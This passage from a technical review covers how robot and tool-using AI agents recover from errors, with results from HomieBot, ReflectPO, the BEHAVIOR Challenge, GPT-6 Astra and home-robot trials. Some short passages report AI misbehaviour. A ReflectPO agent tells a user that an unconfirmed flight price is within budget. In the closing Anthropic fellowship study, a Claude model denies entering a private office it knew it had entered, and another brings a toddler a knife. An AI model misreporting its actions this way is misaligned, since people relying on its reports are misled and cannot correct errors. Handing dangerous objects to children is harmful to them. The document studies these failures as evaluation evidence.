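| Prompt | Put a banana in the fridge. The robot's hand is empty, and it has just opened the fridge |
| Rejected answer | Pick up the banana (failed because the robot was too far away) |
| Preferred answer | Go to the banana (succeeded) |

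The prompt comes from the moment before the failure, so it contains no error report. This pair teaches the planner to walk to the banana first. Avoiding the failure this way is better when possible, but the planner doesn't learn what to do after a failed pickup.

Real failures also make up very little of the training data. Li and colleagues started with 966 demonstrated subtasks and kept 930 after discarding the failures, which leaves only about 36 failures to learn from. The preference data contains 10,104 pairs, so most must come from the other methods they describe, such as reversing the order of two successful subtasks or replacing a valid action name with an invalid one. These pairs teach correct order and format more than recovery.

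The table shows success within EMMOE's limit of 20 steps. Li and colleagues trained HomieBot on 90 of the 100 tasks and ran each task three times.

| Planner | All 100 tasks | 90 training tasks | 10 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.3% | – | – |
| o1 | 28.7% | – | – |
| HomieBot, imitation only | 27.7% | 28.5% | 20.0% |
| HomieBot, with preference training | 30.3% | 31.8% | 16.7% |

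HomieBot outperformed o1, but it had trained on most of the tasks and o1 had seen none, so the comparison isn't a fair test of planning ability. Preference training raised HomieBot's success on the training tasks but lowered it on unseen ones. The drop was only one run, from six successes to five out of 30. A measure of partial progress also fell, from 51% to 43%, which makes poorer generalisation more plausible.

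Li and colleagues also report the share of all replans that occurred in successful episodes. On unseen tasks, preference training lowered this share from 6.6% to 3.1%. Across all tasks, o1 scored highest, at 13.8%, compared with 8.7% for HomieBot with preference training. This share doesn't show whether each replan worked, because a useful correction isn't counted if the robot later fails at something else. The low-level skills also caused many failures that no planner could have prevented. On average, only 22% of attempts to pick up an object succeeded.

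The most common error in successful episodes was that the robot was too far away, and after feedback the planner usually sent it closer. Errors about missing objects were harder to correct. After feedback that an object didn't exist or that the system couldn't recognise it, models sometimes requested it again several steps later, though HomieBot did so less often than the others. The o1 model was more likely than the others to give up after several failures and declare the task impossible.

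### ReflectPO: restarting after the mistake

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) trained models on situations in which a mistake had already happened. The agents in their tests use software tools, for example to manage bookings and customer accounts, and are not embodied, so the results are only indirect evidence about household chores.

They first examined how often Qwen3-8B fixed its errors without help. Another language model identified the errors and checked whether later steps fixed them. About 84% of attempts contained an error, and Qwen3-8B fixed only 19% of its erroneous steps.

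During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each task. Some begin with the same actions and then diverge. The system looks for points where different choices led to very different final scores. It pairs a low-scoring attempt with another that did at least as well, and a stronger language model reads both and writes a hint about what the agent should reconsider. The system then restores the software to its state after the questionable steps, adds the hint, and lets the agent continue.

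A second method looks for loops, where the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results. When it finds one, it restarts the agent at the end of the loop with a hint about what to try instead.

The new actions receive a training signal based on how much the final score improved:

signal = (score after restart − original score) / σ

Here σ measures how much the value of different choices varies across the training batch, and the system limits the signal to between −1 and 1. A positive signal makes the new actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A misleading hint therefore doesn't necessarily reinforce bad behaviour, because a lower final score reduces the signal for the actions that followed it.

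In one example, the agent has to approve or reject product reviews according to whether their authors' accounts are active. It also has to add one review and delete another. It deletes the correct review, announces that it has finished and scores 0.75. The hint is that a review is still pending. After the restart, the agent scores 0.92. If σ were 0.25, the signal would be about 0.67.

The gain was much smaller in an example of a loop. The agent searched a medicine catalogue for "850mg tablet" and found nothing, then made the same kind of search for another drug. The hint was to search by name and check how the catalogue recorded doses. The agent eventually found both drugs by leaving out the word "tablet", but the score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39 because most of the order remained unfinished. With the same σ, the signal would be 0.14.

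Before updating the model, the system removes the hint from the record. The model therefore learns to take the corrective actions given only its own history, including the mistake. Like DAgger, this method trains the agent on situations it reached itself, but it uses scores instead of an expert's answers.

### How much recovery ReflectPO added

Across two sets of tool-use tasks, ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 42.8% for the best competing training method. It raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 33.2% to 36.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best competing method.

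Only part of this improvement came from practising recovery. ReflectPO builds on a standard training method called Reinforce++, which scored 41.3% with the 8B model. Li and Cai first changed only how training assigns credit to individual actions, rewarding a choice if attempts that included it did better than others from the same point. This raised the score to 43.2%. Adding the restarted attempts raised it to 45.4%, about half of the total improvement over Reinforce++. Using only the comparisons between attempts gave 45.3%, so the loop method added almost nothing.

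ReflectPO had a small direct effect on recovery. It raised the share of errors fixed by 2.5 percentage points over Reinforce++, which had barely changed that share. The trained agent still left roughly four in five of its errors unfixed. In the recovery formula, raising r from 19% to 21% lowers the rate of unrepaired errors by only about 3%. ReflectPO also made errors less common, which probably improved the scores more.

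Li and Cai's main example of recovery also shows the agent ignoring a problem it has noticed. The agent sets a budget limit of 20,000 dollars when the user meant 20,000 yuan, then notices the mistake and corrects the limit to 2,857 dollars. The user then asks for a flight costing no more than 2,500 dollars. The agent books one, notes in its reasoning that it can't confirm the price, and still tells the user it is within the limit.

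### What each method needs

No study seems to have compared these methods on the same chores, so we can't rank them by success rate, but we can more easily compare what they require.

| Method | Tested on | Source of the failure signal | Repeated attempts | Extra work during the chore | Restoring an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoloMind | Simulated household chores | Critic's judgement and reports of failed actions | Not needed | Critic's check at each step | Not needed |
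| Reflective Test-Time Planning | Simulated chores and a robot arm | Success report after each action | Not needed | Several evaluations plus training, about three times the time | Not needed |
| HomieBot | Simulated household chores | Executor's error report | Demonstrations with corrected failures | None beyond normal replanning | Not needed |
| ReflectPO | Software tools | Final task score | Eight per task during training | None | Needed during training |

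A household robot would have most trouble getting a reliable failure signal. HoloMind's critic could miss failures or raise false alarms, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Song and colleagues. Such mistakes could do more lasting harm in Reflective Test-Time Planning. If the robot reported a failed grasp as a success, training could make the model more likely to repeat that grasp.

In the household tests, the simulator supplies that report and the evaluator mostly explains it. The researchers checked the evaluator's explanations by having people write them instead. In the scanned homes, success rose only from 19.5% to 21.9%, or about one more chore in every 41. The evaluator's explanations therefore seem good enough, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if the reports of success were wrong.

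It is harder to judge how much time HoloMind's extra model calls take, because Zhu and colleagues measure efficiency in steps. An agent could take fewer steps but spend longer on each one waiting for the critic. HomieBot and ReflectPO have an advantage here because they do the extra work in advance, although HomieBot still calls its planner after every subtask.

Restoring an earlier state is simple for software and usually possible in a simulator, but some household actions, such as slicing a tomato, are irreversible. A household version of ReflectPO would therefore have to do most of its training in simulation. The agent could practise emptying a full sink hundreds of times from the same starting point, but it would learn to recover only from failures that the simulator can produce.

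## Tests with realistic physics, physical robots and real homes

Most of the simulated agents described so far could pick up a mug with a single command. A physical robot has to close its fingers around the mug and may miss it, drop it or knock it over, so every step can fail in more ways.

BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 household activities from Stanford University, poses these problems in a simulator with more realistic physics, including hinged doors, soft objects and liquids. Some of the studies above used BEHAVIOR tasks with written plans or high-level commands, but in the yearly BEHAVIOR Challenge, the contestants' software must control every movement of a robot with a rolling base, a bending torso, two arms and three cameras.

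### Ten thousand commands per chore

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 tasks in seven house-sized scenes. It came with 20,000 demonstrations that people recorded by controlling the robot remotely. The demonstrations averaged 352 seconds, compared with 397 seconds for the 50 tasks of 2025 (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*).

The robot takes 30 commands per second of simulated time, so an average chore needs about 10,500 commands at human speed. TEACh's human Followers averaged 132 actions, but the counts aren't comparable because each BEHAVIOR command moves the joints only slightly. The time limit in the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allows about 39,000 commands for the longest task. That limit is 1.5 times the average human time, so people average about 14.5 minutes.

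Learned policies predict several commands at a time. The policy Larchenko and colleagues entered in 2026 predicts 30 commands, executes the first 26 at double speed, then predicts again. At that rate, an average chore takes about 400 predictions.

### From 12% to 48% in a year

The 2025 results below come from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 winner's results come from 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, and the runner-up's come from its own report. All scores are for test episodes that the organisers kept hidden. The last column shows the average partial score with the full successes removed.

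| Team | Place | Full success | Goal-condition success | Partial score of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 1st, 2025 | 12.4% | 26.0% | 16% |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 2nd, 2025 | 11.4% | 25.1% | 16% |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 1st, 2026 | 48.2% | 68.3% | 39% |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 2nd, 2026 | 41.2% | 61.5% | 35% |

The best full success rate roughly quadrupled, and failed attempts got further. The two years had different task sets and time limits, but robots also improved on the 50 tasks that both years shared. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 as the Robot Learning Collective, came ninth in 2026 even though they raised their goal-condition success on those tasks from 26.0% to 37.1%.

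Fatal errors probably don't come at anything close to a constant rate. If they did, the 2025 winner would have made one about every three minutes of human working time and the 2026 winner one every eight. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* argues that duration was not a fundamental obstacle. Longer chores had more steps, which made full success harder, but the robot could still earn partial credit. The chores it never completed usually contained one step that needed great precision, or a sequence slightly beyond the model's abilities.

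The 2026 scores are consistent with this. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy scored at least 75% on 13 of the 100 tasks and zero on eight. As with Clean All X in TEACh, errors that built up gradually would usually have left some partial credit on those eight tasks, unless each had only one goal condition.

### Why the robots failed

Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures on ten tasks in both years. When an episode had several causes, they split it equally among those causes, so the counts include fractions.

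| Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity, such as failing to pick up or place an object | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%. If the review covered ten episodes per task, dexterity's share of all failures rose from about 37% to 50%. When fewer episodes end early because the robot falls or skips a step, more of them reach the difficult grasps, so this share can rise even if the robot has not become clumsier.

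Many of the 2025 ordering errors came from the training data. The people recording the demonstrations often kept moving the robot after the chore was done, and the policy learned to stop before it had finished. Trimming these endings from the demonstrations removed the cause. Other ordering errors remained. When packing books into a box, the robot sometimes reached for the books before positioning the box, even though it had correctly estimated the current stage.

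The policy could also fail because an object was in a new place. On the bacon task, goal-condition success fell from 75.7% in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test episodes, the tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres lower than in every training demonstration. The robot also failed the other three episodes, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation.

A robot may also need to act differently in situations that look the same. A closed fridge, for example, looks the same before and after the robot has put the food inside. The policy from He and colleagues receives the current image and two earlier ones spanning two seconds, which is usually too short to show whether the food is already inside. They therefore trained a separate model to estimate how far the chore has progressed.

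He and colleagues divided each demonstration into stages of equal duration. Larchenko and colleagues had used such stages in 2025 and found that the boundaries matched the real steps no better than random ones. Larchenko and colleagues switched to stages based on what the robot was doing, yet finished well behind He and colleagues, who also used a much larger model. Better stage labels therefore can't have been decisive, though neither team measured the labels' effect separately.

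### Recovery without examples of recovery

The challenge's demonstrations are all successful, so they show almost nothing about what to do after a mistake. Ross and Bagnell warned of this problem in their analysis of imitation learning. In 2025, the winning robot often missed an object, closed its gripper on nothing and didn't try again, because no demonstration showed a robot reopening an empty gripper.

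The team fixed this with one rule. A fully closed gripper has usually missed its target, so the software opens it and the robot tries again. The 2026 version makes an exception for steps such as pressing a button, where people close the gripper on purpose.

Larchenko and colleagues also tried adding recoveries to the training data. In one trial, they restored simulator states from failed episodes, used coding agents to write short recovery routines, and trained on the resulting data. The success rate for turning on a radio rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. When hanging pictures, the robot stopped making the targeted mistake but still didn't complete the chore.

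In another trial, people took control of the robot at the point of failure and guided it through the recovery, a method close to DAgger. The 70 recordings totaled about nine minutes. Goal-condition success at setting up a coffee station was 36.7% with the recordings and 26.7% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team dropped both approaches. Writing and checking routines for 100 tasks would have taken too long, and the main model closed most of the gap as its training continued. Nobody tested whether the extra data would have helped the final model.

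That model had learned some error recovery anyway. Larchenko and colleagues report that policies trained on a single chore never tried to recover, while one trained on 50 chores made tentative attempts. The policy trained on 100 chores tried more often and with less hesitation. It picked up a beetroot it had dropped, and when it put down a trash bin too early, it dropped the can into it instead of lifting the bin again.

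Training on many chores may help because a mistake in one chore can resemble the normal starting point of another. For example, picking up a dropped beetroot is much like picking up anything else. But the 2026 policy also trained for longer, so the number of chores may not be the only reason. The evidence also consists of observations from videos, not a measured recovery rate.

### Programs that learn from their failures

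Huawei's winning system, HiPhys-RSI, stores much of what it learns as programs. A coding agent reads the task and the human demonstrations, tries out actions in the simulator, and writes a program that specifies what to look for, when to move and what to do if a step fails. The agent then compares the program's log with video of the robot, which may show an object still on the table after the log recorded a successful grasp. It revises the faulty part, runs the program again, and keeps what works for later tasks. People could also make corrections at this stage. During the test, the system chose between these programs and a learned policy, depending on the task.

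This makes recovery part of the program, much like DANLI's hand-written rules, but an agent writes most of the rules after seeing what goes wrong. The published result is for the whole system, so it doesn't separate the programs' contribution from the learned policy's.

NVIDIA's ASPIRE follows a similar cycle of writing control code, tracing failures, revising the code and storing the skills that work. Its reported 100% success rate on BEHAVIOR-1K covers only two tasks. This shows the cycle can produce reliable programs for particular chores, but not how well it would do on the rest. Even Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy did well on 13 tasks, so a small selection can make a system look much better than it is. Huawei's 48.2% is more informative because it covers all 100 tasks.

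The revision matters because code written in advance tends to miss unusual cases. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for a physical two-armed robot. The program located objects in the camera image, built a 3D scene and planned the arm's path. It put a single object into a container in 60% of 20 scenes. When the robot had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two, its success rate was 30%. The program identified objects well but failed almost every time on odd shapes such as clamps.

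### A general model at the controls

GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot during the task instead of only writing a program beforehand. On 14 BEHAVIOR chores, it far outscored Larchenko and colleagues' trained policy, as described earlier. Astra wrote short programs with three kinds of call, which returned camera images, gave the position of each visible point, or moved the robot towards a goal such as a gripper position. An ordinary controller, rather than Astra, moved the joints and reported whether the robot had reached the goal or stalled.

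The team rebuilt these tools several times. At first, Astra issued short bursts of movement and couldn't detect their results. Grasps missed by centimetres until the tools used depth measurements instead of estimating positions from flat images, and the robot fell on long drives until the team limited its speed. In the team's experience, these changes mattered more than the wording of the prompts.

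Astra also practised each chore beforehand. It saved the simulation just before a hard part, tried it, and checked which goal conditions held. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with a human's and retried from the saved state. Once a part worked, Astra wrote down the commands for later use. During the last two days of practice, it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts in rooms with a new layout, so the notes were of some use outside the rooms where it wrote them.

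*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, then attempts ten new scenes with only its notes and code from practice.

Practice and careful control take a lot of time and money. Astra's BEHAVIOR episodes took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars each. Those figures imply that a typical episode covered only about two minutes of simulated time, much less than the average human demonstration. The simulation also paused while Astra was reasoning, whereas a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating.

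He et al. cite an Astra system by SenseNova that attempted each of the 100 tasks once and succeeded on 37%. It took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, including preparation. He et al.'s own system completed 41.2% of the hidden test while processing more than two observations per second. The difference in speed is much clearer than the difference in success rates, which doesn't show which approach is more capable because the two tests used different episodes and one attempt per task leaves a wide margin of error.

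Less resource-intensive systems use a language model to direct learned skills. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* compared methods on five BEHAVIOR chores, with 20 matched starting positions for each. Out of 100 episodes, a policy working alone completed 7, an existing method that combined a planner with a policy completed 14, and the paper's full system, with the language model Kimi K3 as planner, completed 37. The difference is convincing for these five chores because the starting positions were matched, but the comparison doesn't identify which part of the system caused it.

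### Mostly short tasks on physical robots

When Toropov let Astra control the arms directly, it succeeded in 18 of the 20 harder scenes (90%), compared with six of 20 (30%) for the program Astra had written. Each episode cost about 5 dollars, and the setup needed adjustments for the model's response time. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded just 25% of the time on the easier test, so the benefit came from its freedom to choose its own movements as well as its understanding of the instruction.

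All of these scenes involved moving one object to one container. Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, has more varied tasks, but they are also mostly short. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that XDOF runs 16 two-armed tasks 30 times each on physical robots. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later.

Tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl, or pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach, takes one or two main movements. Finding a hidden marker or following an instruction hidden on a note takes a few more. Tying a knot and spreading out a T-shirt are hard mainly because rope and cloth change shape. GPT-6.2 Astra spread out the shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials.

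XDOF can run all 480 trials in a day on six workstations, so even if the robots work around the clock, each trial can take no more than 18 minutes on average, including resetting the table and waiting for the model. The rise from 19.6% to 41.2% is therefore good evidence of better perception and handling, but little evidence that the model can keep track of a chore with dozens of subgoals. Better handling should still help on long chores, since dexterity was the largest cause of failure in BEHAVIOR.

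Progress has also been fast on other tests. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracked five benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best policy reached an 80% success rate grew from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models held the top two places in its ranking. Playground still describes robots as slow and most tasks on physical robots as unsolved. If the recent pace continues for a year, it expects the best system to finish 90% of the hardest tasks on one such benchmark, at about $12 each.

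A robot that responds slowly is less able to recover from errors, as well as less productive. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, writes that Astra pauses for seconds before its next movement. Astra is therefore fast enough to retry a missed grasp on a stationary mug, but not to catch a falling one. It is also too large to run on the robot, so a lost internet connection would leave the robot without a controller unless it had a smaller model on board.

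In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) attempted longer chores with a physical robot. They connected Astra to a humanoid with ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen the system had not seen before, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons, and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. A spatial memory stored what the robot had seen, and after a failed action Astra received the result and could change its next step. These demonstrations show that the approach can work over several trips across a room, but not how reliably.

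### Astra as a checker and a rescuer

A general model can also work alongside a faster robot policy. In one test, Astra checked a robot model's proposed actions before the robot carried them out, and success rose from 5.83% to 25.83%. These percentages would fit 7 and 31 successes in 120 attempts, a larger difference than chance would plausibly explain. Like SayCan's value functions, this method mainly prevents errors, and about three quarters of attempts still failed. A checker that can only reject proposals depends on the robot model eventually suggesting a good one.

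Checking also takes time. If Astra spent three seconds checking each of the roughly 400 predictions in an average BEHAVIOR chore, the checks alone would take about 20 minutes. Checking only risky steps, such as pouring or letting go of a glass, would be faster, but the system would have to identify them.

Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) describes another combination, in which Astra and the robot policy π0.5 shared control of a gripper. Together they succeeded on 48% of selected tasks from RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark.

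Larchenko and colleagues tried a cheaper arrangement in which Astra stepped in only when needed. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watched the robot's cameras for signs that it was stuck, such as repeated failures of the same grasp. When Sol detected a problem, it described it to Astra, which could take control up to three times per episode, for at most 30 seconds of simulated time each. Sol initially reviewed the last ten seconds of footage, but this was too short to recognise many problems, so the team extended it to 30.

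They found no improvement they could attribute to the interventions. In one task, two monitored episodes averaged 67%, compared with 17% for the policy alone, but Astra never took over in one of those two episodes. The combined system scored zero in eight episodes of attaching a camera to a tripod or making cabinet doors.

Astra could often repair the immediate problem. In separate trials, the team turned failures into recovery exercises of 15 to 30 seconds, and Astra solved every one it attempted. But after a rescue, control went back to the learned policy, and a better starting position didn't help if that policy couldn't attach the camera. In the recovery formula, a rescue reduces the effect of one error but leaves the error rate q on the remaining steps unchanged.

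### Models that behave well in text

A controller also has to understand the situation well enough to see when an instruction is dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in December, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Claude models and six everyday scenarios. Each scenario had a written version and a simulated version in which the model controlled a robot.

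The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In a written scenario, the model can read that the person is a toddler and the object is a knife, but a model controlling a robot has to work out both from what it observes and remember them when it acts.

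Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better vision alone wouldn't prevent such denials. They would also make recovery harder, because a person relying on the robot's report wouldn't know that anything needed fixing.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a household robot would make such mistakes. The comparison between text and simulation is more useful because it suggests that a model's good answers about a kitchen are weak evidence of how it would act in one. The same caution applies to the planning tests in which a simulator supplied a correct list of objects.

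### When a person takes over

In a home, the last form of recovery is often a person who takes control remotely. The recovery formula can include this. Let h be the share of the robot's unrepaired errors that a person fixes:

success = (1 − q(1 − r)(1 − h))^n

If the error rate q is 1% and the robot repairs 80% of its errors, it completes a 117-action chore 79% of the time. If a person fixes 90% of the remaining errors, success rises to 98%. That figure measures the robot and its operator together, so a report that gives only the 98% leaves out that the robot itself is no better and needs help with about one chore in five.

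*Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes a household event held in a Beijing apartment in August. Robots tidied a living room, folded clothes, and washed and hung laundry. They also had to stop partway through to take in a parcel and then resume, which tests whether they remember where they left off.

If a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its score. In the clothes-folding event, worth 100 points, a robot that got stuck after earning 55 points would keep all 55. If a person then helped it reach 100, it would receive only 50. The rule encourages autonomy, but the penalty is the same for ten seconds of help as for ten minutes.

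The home-robot company Sunday reports 121 laundry-folding missions in 20 homes, with 99.8% of task time free of remote control. These tests are more realistic than laboratory tests because homes differ in their furniture, lighting and laundry. But the 99.8% figure measures how much of the time the robot worked without remote control, not whether the clothes ended up folded, so a robot that folded every shirt badly could still score 100%.

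The figure doesn't give the number of interventions either. Remote control for 0.2% of the time would mean one intervention per 25 hours of work if each lasted three minutes, or one about every four hours if each lasted 30 seconds.

Remote control could have affected a large share of missions. If each of the 121 missions lasted an hour, remote control would total about 14 and a half minutes. That could be five interventions of three minutes, affecting at most 4% of missions, or 29 interventions of 30 seconds, affecting up to 24%. At 24%, the robot would need help about as often as the one in the formula example, which succeeds without help 79% of the time.

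Time under remote control also doesn't include the work of noticing problems. If an operator watches the robot throughout, the household or the company still has to pay for an hour of the operator's time for every hour of folding. If the operator responds only when the robot calls for help, the robot has to recognise its own failures, and it may not call when it has misfolded a shirt or mistaken someone else's clothes for the owner's.
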